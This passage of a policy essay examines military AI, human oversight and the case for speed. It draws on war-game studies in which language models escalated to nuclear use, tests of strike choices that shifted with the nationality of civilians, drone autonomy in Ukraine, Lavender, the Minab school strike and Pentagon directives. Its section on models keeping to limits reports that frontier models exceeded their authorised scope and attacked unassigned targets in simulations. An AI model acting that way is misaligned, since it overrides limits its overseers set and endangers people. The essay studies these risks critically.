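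This fits Schelling's account of fast responses and false alarms. But it was one game, and the people who designed and played it had to imagine how the machines would behave. Also, changing a setting signals resolve only if the other side can see the setting, which it often can't in a real war. Wong and colleagues recommended further games with other scenarios, and tests of whether new systems are likely to cause escalation.

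Language models made it easier to repeat such games with real AI systems as players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) used five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to run eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. They ran each of three scenarios ten times with each model and gave every action a score that rose steeply with its severity. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

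That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared versions of GPT with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive, but how aggressive depended on the model and its instructions. Results differed depending on whether the researchers asked a model to write out a discussion between the players or simply to state what the team would do. The models also failed to reflect the backgrounds and preferences of the players they were meant to imitate.

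These models are long out of date, and their results are mainly useful as history. But the results did show that a model's choices in a crisis can depend on details in its instructions that a commander might think unimportant.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In the most detailed experiment with more recent models, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

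In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each a number for his analysis (450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of strategic nuclear attack, and 1,000 for full nuclear war), but the models received only descriptions in words. In each turn, there was also a small chance that the program would replace the chosen action with a more severe one, and the other side would not be told that this was an accident.

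At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how far each model escalated. Each figure is a share of the 14 times the model played, counting a game against itself as two.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
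| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action they chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2 the most. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in all eight appearances and won six. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175, a little above nuclear signalling, to 900.

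This may be evidence that time pressure makes AI dangerous, but the games with a deadline also had different stories. Some were about the survival of the government or the fear of a first strike, which would give any player more reason to escalate. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, so his experiment has the same weakness as the aircraft test, in which less time came with a harder picture. He could separate them fairly easily by running each story with and without a deadline.

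His deadlines are also counted in turns, and the models did not have to think any faster. The results therefore concern what a model does when it is told that time is running out. This could still matter to a headquarters that uses AI for advice, because an officer who writes "we must decide by six o'clock" in a request may get a more aggressive recommendation than one who leaves the line out. Testers should try both versions before anyone relies on the model.

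GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war. In one game it chose a wider nuclear campaign (725) and in another a final nuclear warning (950), and both times the accident rule turned its choice into full war. Only Gemini chose full war deliberately, and it did so once. This distinction matters more for judging the model than for judging the risk, because a player that chooses 950 is so close to full war that an accident can cause it, and accidents happened in 86% of the games.

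We can't tell from these games how much a human approver would have helped, because there wasn't one. People also didn't play the same games for comparison. Payne compares the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but those leaders weren't playing a game that somebody had to win. The obvious next experiment is to give one side an officer who must approve every move above a certain level, and to count how many moves the officer rejects.

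The study had also not gone through peer review, as Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) objects that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne did not use the companies' best models. More capable models could have changed the results in either direction, since they might be more careful or just better at winning.

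### How much depends on the question

Models have no country to lose in a nuclear war, and a simulated one does them no harm. People in war games aren't in danger either, but they can imagine what a burning city would mean for their families. It is unclear whether training gives a model anything that works like this fear. A model might therefore act differently in a real crisis, or it might act the same because it can't distinguish a real crisis from a simulated one, and simulations can't show which.

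Payne's instructions also influenced the models' reasoning. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and the models playing that leader then called their reputation for unpredictability an asset. In one story, the instructions said that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this line as a reason to threaten a strategic nuclear attack. A real adviser would presumably ask who had written the line and whether it was true.

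Instructions can make a model more careful as well as more aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical measures to the design of an earlier war game and found that escalation fell substantially. It concludes that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. The result is encouraging, but the conclusion goes rather further than the evidence. If one instruction can restrain a model, another may make it escalate just as easily, and in a crisis many people will be writing instructions.

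The language of a simulation may also affect a model's restraint. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, strengthen that restraint.

A blogger's informal test suggests how large such effects can be. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 on the other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 attempts when the other civilians were Chinese, and in none of 32 when they were American. The sample is small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. However, it comes from a single scenario and did not carry over to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same company.

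An officer who approved strikes one at a time would probably never notice such a pattern. Each recommendation might look reasonable, and he would not see what the model would have recommended for a different country. A tester can check this in an afternoon by changing the country's name and running the question again. Approving individual strikes and testing in advance catch different faults, so an armed force can't assume that either can replace the other.

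Researchers have not yet worked out why models escalate. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own war game with AI players, in which two nuclear powers had a long-standing border dispute, and they argue that the cause needs investigating. If the design of the games causes the escalation, the results are weak evidence of how models would behave in real use. If models learned to escalate from decades of writing about nuclear strategy, better instructions may only hide the problem.

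Newer tests cover a wider range of decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a collaboration between the Pentagon supplier Scale AI and the research institute CSIS, includes arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI says it does not think AI should make nuclear decisions. It adds that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The demand for speed is therefore much weaker for nuclear decisions than for drones and air defence, where officials are openly looking for more autonomy.

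All of these results go out of date quickly because suppliers replace their models so often, and Fitoussi's results differ even between models of the same generation. Testing is still worthwhile, because Payne's games are software and a ministry could run several hundred of them overnight whenever a supplier delivers a new model.

### Whether models keep to their limits

Advance delegation assumes that a machine will stay within the limits people set, but tests in 2026 found that the most capable models do not always do so. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes similar findings about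 an earlier model, which in simulations sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment.

A written instruction is therefore a weak limit on a weapon that such a model controls. If a commander tells a drone to stay north of a river and the instruction is only text that the model reads, nothing enforces it, just as nothing enforced the limit on Knight Capital's account. A separate, much simpler program that disarms the warhead south of the river would work even if the model ignored the instruction, and would add no delay.

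## What current wars show

Attack drones in Ukraine often lose contact with their pilots seconds before they reach a target, so any limits on them have to work when nobody can intervene. In Gaza and Iran, software helped Israel and the United States produce targets faster than their staff were used to checking them. The three wars are evidence on different parts of the argument that speed justifies removing human oversight. That evidence is patchy, since armed forces seldom publish their mistakes during a war.

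### Ukraine and the broken radio link

A typical attack drone in Ukraine carries a camera and a small explosive charge. The pilot watches the video and steers by radio. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. It works best near the target because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone, the jammer is 100 metres from it, and both transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10,000/100)², or 10,000 times, as strong as the pilot's. Hills and buildings may also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends to attack.

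Last-stage guidance gets around this. The pilot flies towards a tank and marks it on the screen while the link still works. Software then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. If the link breaks 500 metres from the tank and the drone flies at 100 km/h, it covers the last 18 seconds alone. The pilot still chose the target but can no longer call off the attack if an ambulance stops beside the tank. A gunner can't call back a shell either, but the drone's software may also lose the tank behind smoke and follow something else.

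The best-known hit rates, published in March 2025 by Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, are 10 to 20% for drones under manual control and 70 to 80% for drones that can navigate by themselves. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit needs nearly seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and 1.3 with it. These are estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and the rates must vary a lot with the jamming and the pilot's skill. Even if they overstate the gain, it is probably large. But the figures mostly compare a drone that can finish its attack with one that has lost contact with its pilot. They don't show that a machine chooses targets better, or faster, than a pilot whose link works.

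The pilot's decision also takes up little of the flight. A drone needs six minutes to fly 10 km at 100 km/h. If the pilot spends ten seconds checking that a vehicle is Russian, removing him would save less than 3% of the flight time. Both armies also use drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which jammers can't affect. The cable adds weight and can snag, but the pilot keeps control until impact. The armies would be unlikely to accept those drawbacks if the pilot's reaction time were the main difficulty.

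A shortage of pilots is a better reason than speed to automate further. An army that wants to launch 100 drones at once needs either 100 pilots or software that lets each pilot manage several. But one pilot could still approve the targets of several drones if their attacks didn't all come at the same moment.

Russia's V2U drone apparently goes beyond last-stage guidance. According to Just Security, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming prevents radio control. This is some of the best evidence that rivals will let machines make decisions in combat. However, the claim that the V2U is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and crews may not often let it choose targets even if it can. Its error rate is unknown, and Russia may not know it either, because a drone without a radio link can't send back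 a picture of what it hit.

In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, small drones hidden in lorries attacked bombers at airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, while software could correct a drone's course after it lost the signal, identify and rank targets, and set off the charge. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the preparations had taken over a year and a half. The planners had plenty of time to choose targets because the bombers were parked, and the software was useful mainly because the drones might lose their signal.

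The Ukrainian drone manufacturers interviewed for Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* all leave the final decision to strike to a person. Matviyuk of Aero Center says automatic targeting would catch fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The companies may want to reassure foreign customers, but soldiers would notice if automatic targeting missed half of their targets. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, similarly finds that drones are becoming more autonomous but still require significant involvement by pilots.

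### Lavender

Public knowledge of AI targeting in Gaza comes largely from anonymous testimony. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

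One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". The check was mainly to make sure that the target was a man. Abraham also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial is compatible with a system that organises information about suspected militants, so the main disagreement is about what officers did with its results. Neither side has published records that would settle the matter, and the 20-second and 10% figures remain claims by witnesses.

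If the witnesses are right, the check was almost useless. An error rate of 10% would mean the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, although the army would not have attacked everyone on the list. An officer who only confirms that a target is male can reject a woman but will approve every man the system has mistaken for a militant. In the break-even condition, b is close to zero for those men.

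A longer check would also have been feasible. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. A team of 62 officers could do the longer check in ten days, working ten hours a day. Israel called up around 300,000 reservists at the start of the war.

The strikes may have had a tighter deadline. The officers described a second program that alerted them when a marked man came home, and he might leave again within hours. But before he came home, analysts could have checked whether he was a militant, and once he was there, they could have used those hours to find out who else was in the building. The officers also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant. If so, many of the deaths resulted from a limit people had set, and a slower review under the same limit would not have prevented them.

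### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the United States called Operation Epic Fury. The United States hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets in the first weeks, according to a report in The Atlantic, summarised in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

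A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure how long anyone had to check each target, because planners chose many of them beforehand and many people can work at once. A hundred reviewers working ten hours each before the war could have spent an hour on every target.

The main software was Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines over 150 sources of data and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and working out how they fitted the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took minutes.

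Reports differ on how much the AI proposed by itself. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a claim that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day through Maven. The New York Times (2026) says Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two accounts may describe the same thing in different words. Even if Claude suggested 1,000 targets, the 1,000 strikes did not necessarily hit those places. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

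Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects in images, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier cited by Military Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has presumably improved since then. The United States also killed at least one civilian in earlier strikes for which it used computer vision to look for threats. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and thinks this may be the first time any armed force has acknowledged civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes.

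### The school in Minab

The worst known American error of the war came on its first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school's land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. The dates below come from the Bloomberg investigation and from Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

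| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and new entrances separate the school from the base |
| 2018 | Commercial satellite images show painted walls and a football pitch |
| 2019 | An American analyst notes changes at the site, in a system with no connection to the main targeting database |
| December 2025 | A satellite image shows people in front of the school |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school |

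The United States therefore had about nine years to notice the walls and six or seven to pass on the analyst's note. The school was a fixed building and the United States chose the day the war started, so nothing Iran did set a deadline for checking it.

Time pressure still played a part. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the administration demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise the targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Surprise is a good reason to strike many targets at the same moment, but it doesn't require checking them all in the last few days. Planners could have left any doubtful sites for the second day.

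Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the normal checks on targets. Centcom keeps a list of fixed targets built up over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Without that comparison, a reviewer who sees walls and buildings at a site labelled a naval base has little reason to doubt the label.

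The reviewers relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report that The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018, so either their imagery was older than that or nobody recognised the school in it.

Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, whose job was to look for civilians, by roughly 90%. Centcom's own team went from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site, though the officials said it is uncertain whether a review would have raised questions about the school. If such a review takes half an hour, ten people working ten hours a day could check 1,000 targets in five days, while one person would need 50. Review that seems too slow for modern war may be slow because its staff was cut.

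A UN fact-finding mission went further than the American officials and concluded that there are reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site without adequately verifying it, and had acted recklessly despite knowing of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the White House replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

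### How much of the error was AI's

None of these accounts shows that an AI system chose the school by itself or mistook it for a military building. The wrong label was years old. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably an ordinary human error rather than new technology. Albergotti agrees and adds that AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search could have turned up the school.

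The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September described a larger role for AI. They said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, although it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, this was a form of automation bias, but staff were trusting the software to check information rather than accepting an answer it had given.

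CNN's sources described nearly the opposite problem. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". Both accounts can be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if different people were at fault. Staff who expect a warning that never comes need to know what their software can't do, but if they ignore warnings, the system needs to block the target until somebody has looked at a recent picture. Adding more alerts would probably not be enough, since 97 e-mails went unheeded at Knight Capital.

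Lawfare makes the most persuasive case for partly blaming the technology, arguing that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and further. Suppose 1% of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets are out of date. An armed force that strikes 100 targets a day will probably hit a wrong site on the first day, and the news may lead it to check the rest. With the same list, a force that uses AI to strike all 1,000 on the first day hits all ten wrong sites before it can learn from any of them.

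AI can also speed up the checking. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some. There may be little conflict between speed and caution for errors of this kind, because software can compare a target's label with the date of its latest picture in well under a second.

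### The hearing of 16 September

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot pass laws, held a hearing on military AI and human rights a few days before the Bloomberg investigation appeared (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses gave a more general warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

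The testimony about Lavender fits this warning well, since an officer with 20 seconds can approve a target without judging it. Minab fits it less well, because people had years to check the school and ran out of time because of a deadline their own government had set. Whether something happens "faster than people can check" always depends on how many people are checking and how long the target list is. An armed force controls both when it plans an attack, but a crew facing an incoming missile can't change either.

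### From strike counts to success

Faster targeting might justify some loss of accuracy if it wins wars, but strike counts are weak evidence that it does. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a machine produced 100 targets in a day, while the army used to produce 50 in Gaza in a year. That is 730 times the old rate. The number of important military sites in Gaza had not grown 730-fold, so many of the additional targets were probably ones that planners would once have considered too minor to list.

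The same is likely to be true within a single campaign, because planners tend to put the most valuable targets first. Hypothetically, a force might be able to hit 600 targets in a day with 1% errors or 1,000 with 2%. The faster pace adds 400 strikes, an increase of two thirds, but raises the number of wrong ones from 6 to 20. A commander who looks only at the total would overlook that the additional strikes have an error rate of 3.5% (14 in 400) and are also the ones that matter least.

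Iran's response suggests that we can learn little about the course of a war from a count. Planners had hoped to paralyse Iran's forces, but Iran attacked American bases in the opening hours. An Army report calls this the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. On 1 March a drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Nobody had detected it, so a faster decision to fire would not have saved them. Witnesses said that the buildings were not fortified against such drones.

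By November the Pentagon had acknowledged 23 deaths and over 850 wounded, and it put the cost of operations and munitions at $48 billion, according to 72news.ru. President Trump was considering new strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes. If the enemy rebuilds a target and the air force hits it again, it is counted twice in the number of targets hit.

Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes in Iran but did not bring strategic success. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the speed was useless. Iran might have hit back harder if the first day's strikes had taken a week, and a campaign can fail politically for reasons unrelated to targeting. We have no slower version of the same war to compare. Still, the figure of 13,000 targets doesn't prove that the pace justified the wrongful strikes that came with it.

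Emil Michael has cited the war as a reason to allow more autonomy. He told senators in May that Directive 3000.09 needs updating partly because of "the lessons we learned in Iran", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space that might have 90 seconds to hit a missile. Both are much more like the ship's gun than a list of buildings, so they don't support checking such lists more quickly.

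Congress has had trouble judging the results. At the start of the war, the Pentagon stopped supporting members' visits to Centcom's region unless Hegseth personally approved them, according to 72news.ru. It refused requests from Senators Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican. The Pentagon's own report on Minab had been nearly complete for months when Hegseth's advisers said they meant to hold it back until after the November midterms, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

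Protecting sources and methods could justify redacting parts of the report, but publishing it would not delay any later strike. A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion.

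## How defence planners write and waive the rules

Directive 3000.09 is the main American rule that requires senior officials to examine an autonomous weapon before troops can use it. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in 2023, and Emil Michael wants to update it because of the war with Iran. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the directive is meant to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks on people or things the commander didn't mean to attack, less likely and less harmful. Since Hegseth's January strategy, officials have created new ways around such rules, while a Senate committee has tried to turn the directive into law.

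### Which weapons need senior review

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, that an operator has selected. It needs no senior review. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself and needs senior review unless an exception applies.

The most important exception in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it must shoot at objects rather than people. Similar defences for unmanned vehicles and ships on operations are also exempt, and so are non-lethal devices, such as jammers, that act on equipment. If American forces wanted to buy the following systems, the rules would probably give these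 results:

| System | What it does by itself | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | No |
| Drone with last-stage guidance | Follows a tank that the pilot has marked | No |
| Harpy | Searches a region for enemy radars and attacks them | Yes |
| Drone like Russia's V2U | Finds and attacks targets without a radio link | Yes |
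| Software that suggests targets to officers | Fires nothing | No, because it isn't a weapon |

The last row shows a large gap in the directive. Maven helped staff plan strikes on Iran much faster than before, but the directive doesn't cover it because it isn't a weapon. Other rules on intelligence and targeting cover that work, but following the directive would not by itself prevent another strike like the one on the school in Minab.

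An autonomous weapon that needs review must pass it twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must approve it for development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael is therefore one of the three officials who must all agree before such a weapon enters development.

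The officials mostly look at plans in the first review and at results in the second. Before development, they check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will break off or request operator input if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area, and that somebody has planned realistic tests. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training, the legal review, and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in a way nobody intended, which is a case where speed makes a weapon safer.

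The directive allows for some failures. It defines minimising them as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. To apply the break-even condition, reviewers are supposed to count the real threats a weapon would miss as well as the wrong targets it would hit. The directive gives no number for an acceptable level, so the decision depends heavily on who the reviewers are.

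An approved weapon may need to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This is a modest burden for a missile whose software changes every few years. It could be a heavy one for a drone that runs on a commercial AI model, since Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their release. If every new model counts as a substantial change, officials may have to review the same drone several times a year, but if none does, the drone will run on models they never reviewed. A sensible compromise would be to approve a range of tested behaviour, rerun the tests automatically on each new model, and call the officials back only when a model falls outside the range.

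West and Strasiser want to use combat trials to help show which autonomous systems deserve expansion. The directive leaves less room for argument about such trials. It counts any operational use as fielding, however the Pentagon bought the weapon, and excludes only tests, exercises and experiments. A system that needs senior review must therefore pass it before a combat trial begins.

### The waiver for urgent military need

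Any of the three under secretaries, or the vice chairman, may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers.

The waiver covers only the approvals and the checks that go with them. Other parts of the directive still require the weapon to be tested, its operators trained and lawyers to examine it. But a waiver removes the three officials who would have asked to see the test results. In a hurry, the remaining duty to test may not make much difference, because a service that knows nobody senior will check its tests has less reason to do them well.

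The Pentagon does not appear to have published a count of reviews or waivers. Congress should know more than the public, because the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. The fiscal 2025 act also requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The missing count of waivers matters to both sides of the argument. Two waivers in 40 cases would suggest that the rule works and is waived only in emergencies, while 30 would suggest that it is a formality. The length of the reviews would be even more useful to know. Officials who say that oversight is too slow could strengthen their case by publishing the average, and critics would have little reason to object. Officials could publish the number of reviews, their median length and the number of waivers without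 revealing anything about a weapon or delaying it.

### A board that can waive more

The barrier-removal board from Hegseth's January strategy can waive much more, because its power covers any requirement that is not in a statute, and Directive 3000.09 is only department policy. On the face of it, the board could waive both senior review, without any urgent need, and the directive's testing rules.

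It isn't clear that the board can override a procedure that the directive reserves for the deputy secretary, and there is no public sign that it has tried. The change is also smaller than it looks, because a secretary of defence could always rewrite or set aside the department's own policies. But a secretary who does that personally has to notice what he is giving up. A board whose job is to remove barriers will see dozens of requests, and may overlook the importance of a weapons test when it is also dealing with hiring forms and disputes over data.

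Such a board is an excellent idea for things like the hiring form. Large organisations collect requirements whose purpose nobody remembers, and somebody should have the authority to drop them. Hegseth could exclude weapons testing and review from the board's remit and still keep nearly all of that benefit.

### NSPM-11 and the missing update

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and orders the secretary of war to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that.

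Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as a shift from governance first to adoption first, which fairly describes the memorandum's priorities. Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and wants the best commercial models available to national security staff "without delay". He also claims, without giving examples, that rivals use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This claim is the first premise of the case for speed.

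However, the same memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and orders officials to produce standard methods for testing them within 120 days. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. If officials apply this requirement seriously, it is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's willingness to accept "imperfect alignment", at least for weapons.

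The definition of controllability is weaker. It is the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed", with no time limit. Knight Capital's staff could monitor and correct their trading system, and they did so after 45 minutes. By the same standard, a swarm of drones might count as controllable if its operator could recall it after the first wrong strike. The 2023 directive is stricter about operator-supervised weapons, because the operator must be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. An updated directive could keep that wording without contradicting NSPM-11.

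No updated directive was publicly known in early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the date, or it may have finished the update and told only Congress. The 2023 text is still the latest public version, so outsiders can't judge which lessons from Iran, if any, Michael has written into the rules.

### A doctrine nobody announced

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The doctrine sets out the official procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg journalists who read the new edition.

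A new chapter on the future describes today's systems as having a human in the loop, and future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", so that people would supervise actions instead of approving them. It says the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Hegseth's January strategy did not go this far. Because the doctrine covers how forces choose and attack targets, it is the clearest official sign that the Pentagon is considering giving up human approval of individual strikes.

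The statement is a prediction, qualified by "may", in a chapter about the future, and doctrine does not cancel the directive. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true because the official was describing the present.

The doctrine's argument is too general, though. "The speed of future warfare" applies to both a missile that arrives in 25 seconds and a naval headquarters that has stood on the same spot for decades. If the chapter specified which decisions people will be too slow to make, planners could work on those and leave the rest alone. It also acknowledges that relying on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them, so staff officers learn what direction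 the Pentagon expects to take without learning what limits they should observe.

### Making refusal expensive

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September requires anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system to sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon group that coordinates defences against drones. If an official doesn't answer a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office, ExecutiveGov reports. The memo doesn't change the rules on operational use. In the corrected copy, dated 5 November, Hegseth writes, "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions." He tells officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent.

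Suppose a safety officer has to decide whether a base near an airport may use a new jammer. She thinks there is a one in five chance that it would disturb the navigation of landing aircraft. She can approve it by signing a form, but if she refuses, she has to write an explanation, the task force will ask about it, and her name goes into a record of risks. When the decision is close, she will probably approve.

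Hegseth has a reasonable answer to this. Before the memo, the officer probably had more reason to refuse the jammer than to approve it. If she approved it and an airliner got into trouble, investigators would find her signature, but if she refused it and a drone later hit a fuel depot, nobody would trace the loss to her. Making her explain a refusal corrects this. Written reasons can also show the manufacturer what to fix, for example if ten officers refuse the same jammer because of its frequency.

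The memo corrects the bias but provides no way to tell when the correction has gone too far. The task force will accumulate records of delays and refusals but, judging by the public description, no records of approvals that ended badly. Hegseth could fix this with little effort by asking for a short written reason for approvals too, and by having the task force record interference and accidents alongside the "risks of inaction". After a year, the task force would have figures for both sides of the break-even condition.

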